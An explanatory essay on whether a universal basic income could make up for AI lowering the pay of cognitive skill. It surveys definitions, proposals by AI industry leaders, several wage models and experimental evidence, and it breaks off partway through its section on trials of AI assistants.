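# Universal basic income and the falling value of cognitive skill under AI: would it compensate, and who would pay?

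## What a universal basic income is, and why AI has changed the case for it

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment of the same amount to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. The idea goes back at least to the 1790s, when the English radical Thomas Spence proposed sharing land rents among all members of a community. It has since had supporters on the left and the right. No country pays a full UBI, meaning one large enough to cover basic needs. Iran has a partial one, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund, averaging about $1,600 in 2019 dollars.

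Supporters have mostly proposed a UBI as a remedy for poverty, or for the loss of factory and clerical jobs to machines. The heads of several large AI companies now also propose it, or something close to it, because AI may cheaply do the kind of thinking that lawyers, programmers and analysts sell. Most workers in these jobs are not poor, and some would still be comfortable after a large pay cut. This raises a harder question than the old one about poverty: can an equal payment to everyone make up for the loss of an advantage that only some people had, and who would fund it?

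### UBI, guaranteed income and negative income tax

The most widely used definition of a universal basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), whose *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is periodic, so a one-off grant does not count. It is made in cash, which recipients can spend as they choose. It goes to each individual, not to the household. It is universal, so the rich get it too. It is also unconditional, which means nobody has to show a low income, a job or a willingness to look for one. The definition does not specify the amount, the source of the money or which existing benefits the payment would replace, and most of the serious disagreements are about these.

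People often use the term much more loosely than this. As the IMF (2018) noted, "universal basic income" experiments have included payments to a selected group of unemployed people in Finland, to adults in Kenya for 12 years and to randomly chosen households in California. Many of these are better described as a guaranteed income, which goes only to people below some income or shrinks as income rises. Stanford's *What is Basic Income?* similarly distinguishes a payment to all members of a community from one that targets specific residents.

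A negative income tax is a guaranteed income run through the tax system, and the payment shrinks by a fixed share of each dollar earned. The table shows what three people would receive in a year if each scheme had a top payment of $10,000. The guaranteed income stops at $20,000 of earnings, and the negative income tax payment shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned.

| Yearly earnings | UBI | Guaranteed income | Negative income tax |
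|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $12,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| $150,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

The term "basic income" is used loosely, as in Ontario's 2017 pilot. The pilot paid a single person up to $16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned, so the payment reached zero at $33,978 of earnings. A couple got up to $24,027, well under twice the single rate. An explainer on the LSE blog objects that such payments are neither individual nor unconditional, which is correct under BIEN's definition.

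A UBI and a negative income tax differ less than the table suggests, because a UBI needs a tax to fund it. Suppose a flat 50% tax on all earnings pays for the $10,000. Someone who earns *y* then ends up with 10,000 + 0.5*y*. Suppose also that the negative income tax in the table comes with a 50% tax on earnings above $20,000, the point where the payment runs out. The worker on $12,000 then ends up with $16,000 under either scheme, and the lawyer on $150,000 with $85,000. Under the UBI the lawyer gets a $10,000 payment and a $75,000 tax bill, and under the negative income tax only a $65,000 tax bill. The schemes differ mostly in timing and visibility. A UBI arrives whatever happened to a person's income last month, while a negative income tax payment has to wait until the tax office knows what that income was.

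The table also shows that if the lawyer's earnings fall from $150,000 to $90,000, the payment does not change under any of the three schemes, which is awkward for the argument that AI strengthens the case for a UBI. The UBI pays $10,000 both before and after the fall, and the other two schemes pay nothing at either point.

### What economists measure when they measure the value of skill

The return to cognitive skill is how much more a worker earns for a given amount of extra measured cognitive ability, other things equal. To estimate it, researchers give a large sample of adults a test, usually of numeracy or literacy, and fit an equation of this kind:

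ln(hourly wage) = *a* + *b* × test score + controls

The score is in standard deviations, and the controls include work experience and sex. The coefficient *b* is the return. If *b* is 0.18, a worker who scores one standard deviation above another earns roughly 18% more. *Returns to Skills around the World* (Hanushek et al., 2015) found this average return for mid-career workers, using an OECD survey of more than twenty mostly rich countries. The United States had the highest return, 28%, and the Nordic countries were among the lowest at 12 to 15%.

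The skill premium is a cruder measure but easier to obtain. It is the ratio of high-skilled to low-skilled wages, usually measured as graduate pay divided by non-graduate pay. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median full-time worker with a bachelor's degree earned $1,248 a week in 2019, and the median worker with only a high-school diploma earned $746, a ratio of about 1.67. Both measures were high in rich countries before generative AI, though they varied a good deal between countries.

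The return to cognitive skill and the pay advantage of graduates need not move together. A degree brings contacts and a credential as well as skill, and people who get one differ from those who don't in other ways. If AI lets a mediocre drafter of contracts write as well as a good one, the return to cognitive skill could fall among lawyers while graduates as a group kept their pay advantage over everyone else.

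The skill premium can fall without anyone getting poorer. Suppose graduates earn $90,000 and non-graduates $50,000, a ratio of 1.8. If non-graduate pay rises to $60,000, the ratio drops to 1.5, but graduates still earn $90,000. Their loss is relative, a fall in position compared with others. An absolute loss is a fall in one's own real income, and it calls for a different remedy.

### From routine jobs to professional ones

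Earlier automation arguments for a UBI focused on less educated workers. Andrew Yang, who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every American adult, talked about truck drivers, shop assistants and call-centre staff. This fitted economists' standard account of computers at the time, which Autor, Levy and Murnane set out in 2003. In that account, computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, and make people who solve open-ended problems more productive. Computers therefore raised the value of cognitive skill, and the educated workers who benefited were an obvious group to tax to fund a UBI.

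Both pictures appear in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), the transcript of a seminar held before ChatGPT came out. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, gave driverless cars as an example of sudden displacement, because they would put Uber and Lyft drivers out of work. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected the price of "intelligence" to fall sharply, with "enormous implications for the wages for cognitive labour".

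The second picture has since become the common one. Quartz's *AI is coming for our jobs* cites a Goldman Sachs report that puts computer programmers, legal assistants, copyeditors, accountants and auditors among the workers most at risk. The futurist Martin Ford, who has argued for a UBI for over fifteen years, told Quartz that AI would be "sort of the opposite" of the pandemic, when professionals worked from home and low-paid workers in hospitality and retail suffered most. The blog post *UBI* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in a May 2025 interview of mass job losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, especially at entry level.

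If this is right, it changes who could fund a basic income as well as who would need one. Under the older proposal, taxes on well-paid knowledge workers would have supported displaced drivers. Now the knowledge workers may need the payment themselves, and the tax base would shrink as the claims on it grew. Supporters would then have to look to the owners of capital, whose share of national income would presumably rise as the share paid for work fell.

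### What the technology leaders propose

Altman has moved from cash towards shared ownership, though he was already saying "Make everybody an owner" at the 2022 seminar, in a discussion of his plan for an American Equity Fund financed by taxes on companies and land. Quartz quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025 that he was still "kind of excited" about a UBI. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes him telling Von that he "used to be really excited" about it and would now prefer an ownership share in whatever AI creates. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that by May 2026 he thought fixed cash payments alone were not enough, and favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute".

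By then, OpenAI had published its own version, a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's policy ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and the size of the stake was still unclear months later. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported very preliminary talks about giving the US government 5% of the company, with the hope that other AI laboratories would do the same. Investors told Axios that it looked like a PR stunt. Senator Bernie Sanders also wants a fund, but according to Fortune (2026), his bill would make the stake compulsory and set it at 50%.

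Economists use the term universal basic capital for proposals to give every person a share in income-producing assets, either instead of a cash payment or alongside one. These proposals differ less from a UBI than the rhetoric implies. To the recipient, a fund that pays everyone an equal monthly dividend is a UBI, except that the amount rises and falls with the profits of the companies the fund holds.

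Elon Musk's proposal is larger but less detailed. In April 2026 he called for a "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* reproduces the post, which gives no payment amount and no tax to fund it. Musk argues in the post that prices will not rise, because AI and robots will increase the supply of goods by far more than the payments increase the supply of money. He repeated the idea outside the White House on 29 September. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* that when Musk added that everyone would get better medical care than he does now, a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job".

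Of the three, Amodei attaches the most conditions to a UBI. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI may be "a more general economic substitute for human cognitive abilities" than earlier technologies. His first recommendations are better statistics and measures to keep people in work. He would consider a UBI only if displacement is large and permanently lowers the demand for labour, and he would fund it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. An Anthropic company page with the same title as the essay summarises an Economic Policy Framework that follows the same progression and adds unemployment figures. At 5% unemployment, it recommends training grants, wage insurance and wider use of capital accounts. At 10%, the priority is more generous unemployment insurance. Basic income appears only in a third scenario of "unprecedented" unemployment,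 alongside sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing, and Anthropic says it is less certain of the right answers there.

Musk and Anthropic both tie the payment to unemployment, but the value of cognitive skill could fall with very little unemployment. An analyst might keep the same job at two thirds of the pay, or take a worse one, and never show up in the unemployment rate. Anthropic's framework acknowledges this and says governments should watch wages too, but its scenarios are still based on unemployment. White (2025), in *From innovation to inequality*, is more explicit that the growing calls for a UBI cover people who "see their pay drop" as well as those who lose their jobs. Wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job, is the measure on Amodei's list that best fits a pay cut. Unlike a UBI, it depends on what the individual lost.

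In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, published on BIEN's news site, Mureithi (2026) warns that a guaranteed payment could become a convenient way for powerful companies to buy public acceptance of disruption while ownership stays concentrated. This is a good reason to consider who is proposing a UBI and to read the proposals closely, but it has no bearing on whether a UBI would work.

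### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the case for a UBI as an answer to the falling value of cognitive skill looks like this:

1. AI lowers the pay of cognitive skill.
2. The people who lose by this are owed compensation, or need help.
3. An equal payment to everyone supplies what they are owed or need.
4. Someone other than the losers can pay for it.
5. Recipients will behave as supporters hope, and voters will adopt the scheme and keep it.

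Therefore a UBI would make good the loss. The conclusion needs all five, and each has serious opponents.

Reason's article disputes both the opening premise of the argument and its conclusion. It holds that three centuries of labour-saving machines have left more jobs than before, and that AI is following the same pattern. Its example is translation, where prices fell, people bought more of it, and translators specialised in legal and medical texts, used AI themselves or left the trade. The article then argues that unconditional cash leads people to work less, so a UBI would cause the joblessness it was supposed to cushion. Trials of cash payments have found mostly modest reductions in work. The translation example is weaker than the article suggests, because falling prices and translators leaving the trade are compatible with their skill being worth less, which is all the opening premise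 requires.

The people who are "owed" a payment are different from those who "need" one. A lawyer whose income drops from $200,000 to $120,000 has lost a great deal but needs nothing from the state, while a cleaner on $25,000 may need help badly despite having lost nothing to AI. A supporter of the argument has to decide whether the payment is for loss or need, since an equal sum large enough to matter to the cleaner may make little difference to the lawyer. Quartz makes the same point about a payment of $10,000 a year, which "wouldn't begin to scratch the surface" of what the top tenth of earners used to make.

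The economist Daron Acemoglu objected in 2019 that governments should avoid paying transfers to the same people they tax, which is what a UBI does. He also called replacing all other welfare with a UBI a "terrible idea". Gale, who is more favourable to a UBI than most economists, told the 2022 seminar that he supports one as a supplement to existing benefits, even before considering the downside of AI. But when the moderator asked what to do if labour income went to zero, Gale said he didn't know.

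Political resistance to a basic income has eased a little. *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz now says the question of a basic income deserves serious consideration, and that his digital minister has suggested one could cushion the disruption from AI. However, the head of the Federal Employment Agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over 15 years and a similar number of new ones to appear.

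Someone could reject every step of this argument and still want a UBI. Mureithi separates a narrow case, in which the payment manages the damage from automation, from a broader one, in which economic security should not depend entirely on having a job and everyone should share in what AI produces. The broader case does not depend on cognitive skill losing value. But it does not include restoring what a displaced lawyer or programmer used to earn, so it cannot replace the narrow case on the question of whether a UBI would compensate them.

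## How AI could raise or lower the pay of cognitive skill

The argument for a UBI assumes that AI will lower the pay of cognitive skill, but theory alone does not settle whether it will. AI could raise able people's pay, as computers did from the 1980s, or lower it by giving everyone else the same abilities. Most of the recent models predict that the return to cognitive skill will fall. They differ on how far it will fall and who will lose, and in some, skilled people still end up richer than before.

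### Complements and substitutes

The economist Glenn Loury (2026), writing in the online magazine UnHerd, asks whether AI will be a complement to human intelligence or a substitute for it. Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, as cheap petrol does for cars, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable, as cheap electric light did for candles.

If AI complements cognitive skill, it adds most to the people who are already best. A top lawyer with AI, for example, can search far more case law in a day and still supply the judgment about which cases matter. Loury compares this with Sherwin Rosen's economics of superstars, in which a singer slightly better than her nearest rival can reach millions more listeners and earn far more. Small differences in ability would then lead to large differences in pay.

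Loury compares AI that substitutes for cognitive skill to eyeglasses, which stopped poor sight from shutting people out of reading, driving and fine craft work, without giving anyone exceptional sight. Eyesight now matters little for most jobs, and AI might likewise make differences in cognitive skill matter little. A nurse practitioner with diagnostic software could come close to a specialist's judgment in some cases, which would shrink the specialist's advantage.

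Loury expects AI to be mainly a complement to high ability "in the near to medium term", so that inequality widens before any levelling begins. He puts most weight on judgment. A junior analyst can have AI produce a polished financial report in seconds, but it takes a seasoned analyst to notice that the assumptions make no sense. He also thinks the effect depends on more than the technology, since the same tool may make a well-trained user more productive and replace a poorly trained one. His expectation is informed but not based on an estimate, and he thinks people and firms would adapt over time in ways that soften the effect.

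AI can make every worker more productive without changing the return to cognitive skill. If it raises everyone's output by 20%, a worker who was 18% ahead of a colleague is still 18% ahead. The return falls only if weaker workers gain proportionally more than stronger ones, which can happen even when everyone gains.

### How simplification works

The most detailed model of this possibility comes from Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. They treat each occupation as a bundle of tasks. For a task that only people can do, a worker's output is

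output = *ℓ* × *γ* × *f*(*h*, *r*)

Here *ℓ* is the share of working time spent on the task, *γ* is how productive people in general are at it, *h* is the worker's skills and *r* is the skills the task requires. If a machine can also do the task, its output simply adds to the worker's, which makes the two perfect substitutes in that task. The function *f* has two parts:

*f*(*h*, *r*) = (general value of the worker's skills) × exp(−*η* × shortfall²)

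The first part makes a more skilled worker better at every task. The second reduces a worker's output when their skills fall short of the requirement, and this penalty rises with the square of the shortfall. With several skills, the penalty depends on the sum of the squared shortfalls.

AI can change this equation in three ways. Augmentation raises *γ*, so everyone does the task faster. Automation shifts the task to machines, and workers spend their time on the remaining tasks. Simplification lowers *r*, the skill the task requires, so less skilled workers can do it. Economists had modelled augmentation and automation for years, but simplification is a new addition that expresses the eyeglasses case mathematically.

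If a drafting task requires verbal skill of 5 on a seven-point scale, a lawyer with a skill of 5 meets the requirement and a paralegal with 3 falls short by 2. Althoff and Reichardt estimate *η* at 0.044, so this shortfall cuts the paralegal's output by about 16%. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, the shortfall drops to 1 and the penalty to about 4%, and the paralegal produces about 14% more than before. The lawyer gains nothing from the change because the lawyer had no shortfall. The lawyer still drafts better, because skill also raises output through the first part of *f*, but the gap has narrowed.

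The lawyer's pay can fall in this example even though the lawyer's output has not. More people can now draft competently, so some of them move into drafting work and its price drops. In the model, workers choose an occupation each year based on the wage, what they would learn there, and a switching cost equivalent to a 29% wage loss. Prices then adjust until supply meets demand in all 93 occupation groups.

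### From survey data to a wage forecast

The estimates of how skill affects pay come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), which has followed a sample of Americans since they were teenagers or young adults. Participants took the US military's aptitude tests, which measure manual, mathematical, technical and verbal skill. Questionnaires on sociability and self-esteem measure social skill. The survey also records participants' jobs and wages, which Althoff and Reichardt follow from age 25 up to 2022.

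They then fit an equation that is roughly

ln(wage) = ln(price of the occupation's output) + general value of skills − *η* × average squared shortfall

Comparing people in the same occupation who have different skills separates the general value of a skill from the loss caused by being underqualified. Mathematical skill has the largest general effect on pay, followed by social skill. The survey measured skills only at the start of working life, so the model estimates later skills from each person's job history, assuming that people learn by doing tasks somewhat beyond them.

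The effects of AI come from a separate set of ratings. Althoff and Reichardt took 19,530 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and asked language models how far AI would speed up, take over or simplify each task. The main results use Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a model from 2024. The prompts described slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. Qwen rated 22% of tasks as automatable in that scenario and estimated that AI would save 25% of the time on average. The most common change in a task's skill requirement was a drop of one point out of seven.

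In the model's moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%. The 90–10 ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24%, from about 3.0 to about 2.2. The ratio falls by 13% with slow progress and 33% with rapid progress. Augmentation alone would raise average wages by 22%, and automation alone would raise them by 8%. Simplification alone would lower them by 3%, because people who do easier tasks learn less. But simplification accounts for the whole fall in inequality, and without it inequality would rise slightly.

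In this scenario, the pay of most high-skilled workers falls relative to the average but not in absolute terms. Pay at the 99th percentile hardly changes, and the gains are larger further down the pay scale. Someone who earned four times the average wage before AI would earn about the same afterwards, but only 3.1 times the new average. That person would lose the advantages that depended on the bigger lead, such as being able to afford a house in a sought-after district.

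Althoff and Reichardt estimate that verbal skill loses the most value and that manual and mathematical skill lose the least. They measure each worker's welfare gain as the permanent pay rise that would make the worker equally well off. The average long-run gain is 37%, and each extra point of verbal skill is associated with a gain about 0.8 percentage points smaller, so even very articulate people gain a lot. When they match skills to college majors, engineering, mechanics and architecture gain value relative to other majors, while law, political science and philosophy lose value.

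In the model, architecture and engineering jobs have one of the largest rises in employment share and one of the largest falls in average pay. The average falls because less skilled people enter the field once AI has simplified it, so the fall does not mean that each engineer takes a pay cut. Financial clerks are worse off, because AI automates much of their work and many of them have to leave the occupation.

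### Adoption costs and the assumptions behind the result

Those results assume that every worker uses AI and that learning to use it costs nothing. In 2024 surveys, less educated Americans used AI less at work than more educated people in the same occupation. Althoff and Reichardt use this gap to estimate the cost of adopting AI, which they put at 28% of output for workers in the bottom quarter of learning ability and 22% for those in the top quarter. In their model, a firm adopts AI for a worker only if the gains exceed this cost.

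With adoption costs, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15% and average wages rise by only 0.3%. For pay at the 90th percentile to hold steady while the ratio fell by 15%, pay at the 10th percentile would have to rise by about 18%, which is unlikely when the average barely rises. Pay near the top therefore almost certainly falls in absolute terms, which undermines the reassuring part of the original result. Stanford's summary of the research, SIEPR's *Study*, reports that AI will "ultimately increase wages for all workers", which fits only the version without adoption costs. Althoff and Reichardt call the version with costs conservative because the costs should fall as the technology matures. That is reasonable, and it would make the absolute losses temporary.

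The fall in inequality depends mainly on the simplification ratings, which are a language model's guesses about future AI. Some outside evidence supports them. In one experiment cited in the paper, AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14% on average and by 34% among the less skilled, with little effect on the most skilled. The wording of job advertisements has also become less specialised since 2022 in the occupations rated easiest to simplify. But an experiment at Google, also cited there, found larger gains among senior developers.

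Loury would probably dispute the ratings for judgment. He thinks judgment will become scarcer and more valuable as AI takes over routine analysis, while the language models' ratings place "judgment and decision making" and critical thinking among the skills AI simplifies most. If Loury is right about the junior analyst, the ratings overstate how much AI simplifies the skills that well-paid professionals sell. This is the most important disagreement between the two accounts, and wage data from before AI cannot resolve it.

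The model also largely leaves out Loury's superstars. Augmentation multiplies everyone's output in a task by the same factor, so AI cannot directly help the most able workers proportionally more than others. The method allows for AI making tasks harder, but no task's average skill requirement rises in the ratings. Even before AI is introduced, the model understates top earners' pay, with the top 1% receiving 2% of all wages, compared with 5% in the survey data. The model is therefore more informative about ordinary solicitors than about star litigators.

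The rapid scenario assumes that AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks, but Qwen rated only 37% of tasks as automatable in it. Most work therefore stays with people even though AI is supposedly better at it. The economic model also omits unemployment, the creation of new kinds of task and income from capital. Althoff told SIEPR that the research makes "the more optimistic case" about AI and inequality, which seems a fair description.

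### A smaller effect from a different model

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, leave out simplification altogether and still find that the less educated gain more. In their model AI is a machine that gets more productive, by different amounts in different occupations. In a simplified version, the effect on an occupation's wage relative to others is

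% change in relative wage ≈ (*σ* − *ψ*) / (*σ* + *κ* − 1) × % change in relative cost

The first elasticity, *σ*, measures how readily employers replace workers with machines. The second, *ψ*, measures how much more of the occupation's output customers buy when it gets cheaper. The third, *κ*, measures how easily workers change occupation. If *σ* is larger than *ψ*, replacement outweighs the extra demand and the occupation's relative wage falls.

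Suppose AI cuts an occupation's relative cost by 10%, with *ψ* at 1.34, as in the paper, and *κ* at 3.6, its value for middle-aged workers. If *σ* is 2.5, about the value for scientific technicians, the occupation's relative wage falls by roughly 2.3%. If *σ* is 0.9, the lowest value Carpena and Galle allow, the relative wage rises by about 1.3%. AI can therefore be a substitute for workers in one occupation and a complement to them in another. In both cases, the relative wage changes less when workers can move easily between occupations.

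Their full model has nine occupation groups, and real wages rise in all of them, by about 3.5% for scientific technicians and 4.8% for mechanics and transport workers. After accounting for changes in employment and hours, income rises by 9.3% for people who did not finish high school and 8.55% for people with postgraduate degrees. This narrows the relative income gap between them very slightly. If a postgraduate had earned three times as much as a dropout, the ratio would fall to about 2.98.

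The effect is so small partly because the assumed AI shock is modest. Carpena and Galle base it on an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4, a 2023 model, finished tasks 25% faster, and they scale that figure up or down for other occupations. Their results reflect a useful assistant of that generation, and stronger AI could have much larger effects. They also show that real wages can fall for some groups if machines replace workers easily enough, especially if those workers cannot easily move elsewhere.

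### Winners and losers within the same job

Averages for education groups or occupations can hide large individual losses. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models what happens within an occupation when AI takes over one of its tasks. Workers in the model must do every task in their occupation, including those they are less good at, and automating one task frees time for the others. If AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who excelled at it earns less, while a colleague who is better with clients earns more because they can spend more of the day on client work.

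To quantify this, Freund and Mann need to know how good people are at tasks they may never have done. They also use the NLSY79, and infer skills from wages and job choices. For example, economists and software engineers both write code, but economists also write prose. If a person has worked in both occupations, Freund and Mann can infer their coding skill from their wage as an engineer, and then their writing skill from their wage as an economist. Someone who has only ever been an economist was presumably not good enough at coding to do better as an engineer.

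In their simulation of language models, office workers who chose the job because they were good at processing information lose the most. They leave for their next-best occupation at much lower pay. Colleagues who are good at dealing with customers or coordinating people stay and earn more. The people who gain the most are those whose weak information-processing skills had kept them out of these jobs. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, largely because different people now do the work.

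These are absolute losses, and neither an occupation's exposure to AI nor its average wage would show who suffers them. The model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out the fall in price that causes much of the loss in Althoff and Reichardt's account. It isolates the effect of a changed job and does not forecast total pay.

Whether automation raises or lowers an occupation's pay may depend on which of its tasks are automated first. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost their simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and were left with problems that needed specialist knowledge. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as computing prices, and were left with counting and stocking, which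 almost anyone could do.

| US occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson find this pattern across 303 US occupations. They measure a task's expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in its description is, comparing job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. Pay fell, relative to other occupations, where automation removed expert tasks, and rose where it removed inexpert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction. This is the only model here whose main prediction is supported by four decades of wage data, although the data concern earlier computers that followed explicit rules. Like Freund and Mann's averages, the figures also mix changes in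 individual pay with changes in who does the job.

The same task can require expertise in one job but not in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson suggest that basic coding may be inexpert work for a senior software engineer but the main expertise of a junior developer. A coding assistant could then raise the senior engineer's pay and lower the junior developer's. This partly reconciles Loury with Althoff and Reichardt, since AI could complement people at the top of a profession while exposing those at the bottom to more competition.

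Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence*, models a skill such as programming as having three levels. Basic literacy is still useful for directing AI and checking its output, and advanced expertise still earns a premium, but AI directly replaces people in between. In the model, a middling programmer then earns no more than a basic one, despite years of extra training. A school that used past wages to guide students would steer them toward this middle level, where the training no longer raises their pay.

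Peterson assumes this wage pattern and does not derive it from how firms use AI, so the model cannot be used to predict whether it will occur. In the model, pay for both basic and middling skill falls as AI grows, while pay for experts could rise or fall. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) similarly assumes that AI complements cognitive labour less than manual labour. The ratio of cognitive to manual wages then falls as AI spreads, but this result adds little evidence because it follows so directly from the assumption.

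### If AI can do all cognitive work

In all these models, people keep some tasks that AI does not take over. In the limiting case they keep none, and the pay of skilled workers falls in absolute terms as well as relative to that of other workers. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a worker who is a perfect substitute for AI earns a wage equal to the price of AI, while workers whom firms need both to use AI and to build it gain throughout.

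No firm will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same output. If AI reviews a contract for $5 and a lawyer takes two hours to do it, the lawyer can earn at most $2.50 an hour for this work. A lawyer who is twice as fast can earn $5 an hour. The faster lawyer still earns double, so the return to skill within contract review has not changed, even though both have lost nearly all their earnings from it. They would leave for work that AI cannot do as cheaply, where legal skill may be worth nothing.

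Autor and Thompson treat this as one of two broad futures. In the other, new kinds of expertise keep appearing, as they did when "data scientist" and "social media manager" became recognised occupations. They reject the idea that the amount of expertise to master is fixed, but they warn that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose old expertise lost its value. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became programmers. If AI could also soon learn each new kind of work, new expertise would not protect pay either.

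The standard reply to the limiting case is that people will still have paid work even if AI is better than they are at everything. It relies on comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to the economist David Ricardo in 1817. The argument is that an hour of AI spent on one task is not available for another, so AI will be used where its lead is greatest and people will do the rest. The table shows an invented example in which AI is better at both tasks.

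| | Research reports per hour | Tutoring sessions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 4 |
| A person | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that before AI, a skilled person could write a report in an hour and sell it for $100, while anyone could tutor for $20 a session, or $40 an hour. AI then becomes available for $100 an hour, and the price of a report falls to $10. An hour of AI tutoring would bring in only $80, less than it costs, so AI writes reports and people tutor. The reply is correct that everyone still has work, but the skilled person's pay has dropped from $100 an hour to $40, the same as everyone else's. People who already tutored earn the same as before and can now buy reports at a tenth of the old price.

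The reply also depends on AI being scarce. If chips and electricity became so plentiful that an hour of AI cost $4, AI could tutor for $1 a session, and nobody could earn more than $2 an hour by tutoring. Reports would cost only 40 cents, so $2 would buy more than it does today, but not more land or anything else that AI does not make cheaper. Comparative advantage gives people a reason to trade with AI, but it does not guarantee that their wages will cover the rent, or provide any reason to expect the old premium for cognitive skill to survive.

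The table below sets out who loses in each account, and whether the loss is relative or absolute.

| Account | What AI does | Who loses | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loury, near to medium term | Complements high ability | People of ordinary ability | Relative; absolute for some whose routine work AI takes over |
| Althoff and Reichardt, no adoption costs | Simplifies tasks | High earners, especially those who rely on verbal skill | Relative |
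| Althoff and Reichardt, with adoption costs | Simplifies tasks, at a cost of about a quarter of output | High earners | Relative, and almost certainly absolute near the top |
| Carpena and Galle | Makes machines more productive, most of all in office and technical work | The highly educated | Relative and very small |
| Freund and Mann | Automates information processing | Specialists in the automated tasks | Absolute |
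| Autor and Thompson | Automates either expert or inexpert tasks | Workers in occupations that lose their expert tasks | Relative to other occupations, sometimes absolute |
| Peterson | Replaces middling skill | People with middling skill, and to some extent those with basic skill | Absolute, by assumption |
| Limiting case, AI scarce | Replaces people where its lead is greatest | The cognitively skilled | Relative and absolute |
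| Limiting case, AI abundant | Can replace people in every task | Everyone who lives by selling labour, with the furthest fall for the skilled | Absolute in terms of land and other things AI does not make cheaper |

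## What wages and hiring show so far

Evidence on whether AI is lowering the pay for cognitive skill comes from experiments and labour-market studies. In the experiments, researchers give some workers an AI tool and measure how much better they do a task. Most found that AI narrows the performance gap between strong and weak workers. The labour-market studies track pay and employment in "exposed" jobs, where AI can do or speed up much of the work. Pay has changed much less than the experiments would suggest, and the clearest change so far is that US employers hire fewer young people into exposed jobs.

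### Trials of AI assistants

The best-known experiments tested early generative AI chatbots and autocomplete tools, which offered a draft or suggestion and left the worker to decide what to do with it. Noy and Zhang (2023) tested ChatGPT on professional writing, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested an assistant with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed the rollout of an assistant to customer-support staff, and Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with software developers. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues summarise the results as follows.

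| Experiment | Participants | Average effect | Effect on weaker workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 graduate professionals | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | Larger than average |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 30–34% more |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | 12.2% more tasks, done 25.1% faster | About 43% better, against 17% for the stronger half |
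| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks | Larger for the less experienced |

Gains like these can quickly shrink a strong worker's advantage. Suppose a strong consultant's work was worth 1.5 times as much as a weak colleague's. If the weak consultant improves by 43% and the strong one by 17%, the ratio falls to about 1.23. If pay followed output, the strong consultant's pay premium would fall by more than half.

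These experiments compared people who did the same kind of work and had already passed similar hiring tests. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI also narrows the performance gap between people with different levels of education. In late 2025 they asked 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 to answer an email from a boss about a business problem, and gave a randomly chosen group an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without AI, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated. With AI, the difference was 0.139, about three quarters smaller.

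Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The people who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them kept a small part of their gain. But most of the levelling disappeared without the assistant, and the more educated users were again ahead, by 0.2 standard deviations.

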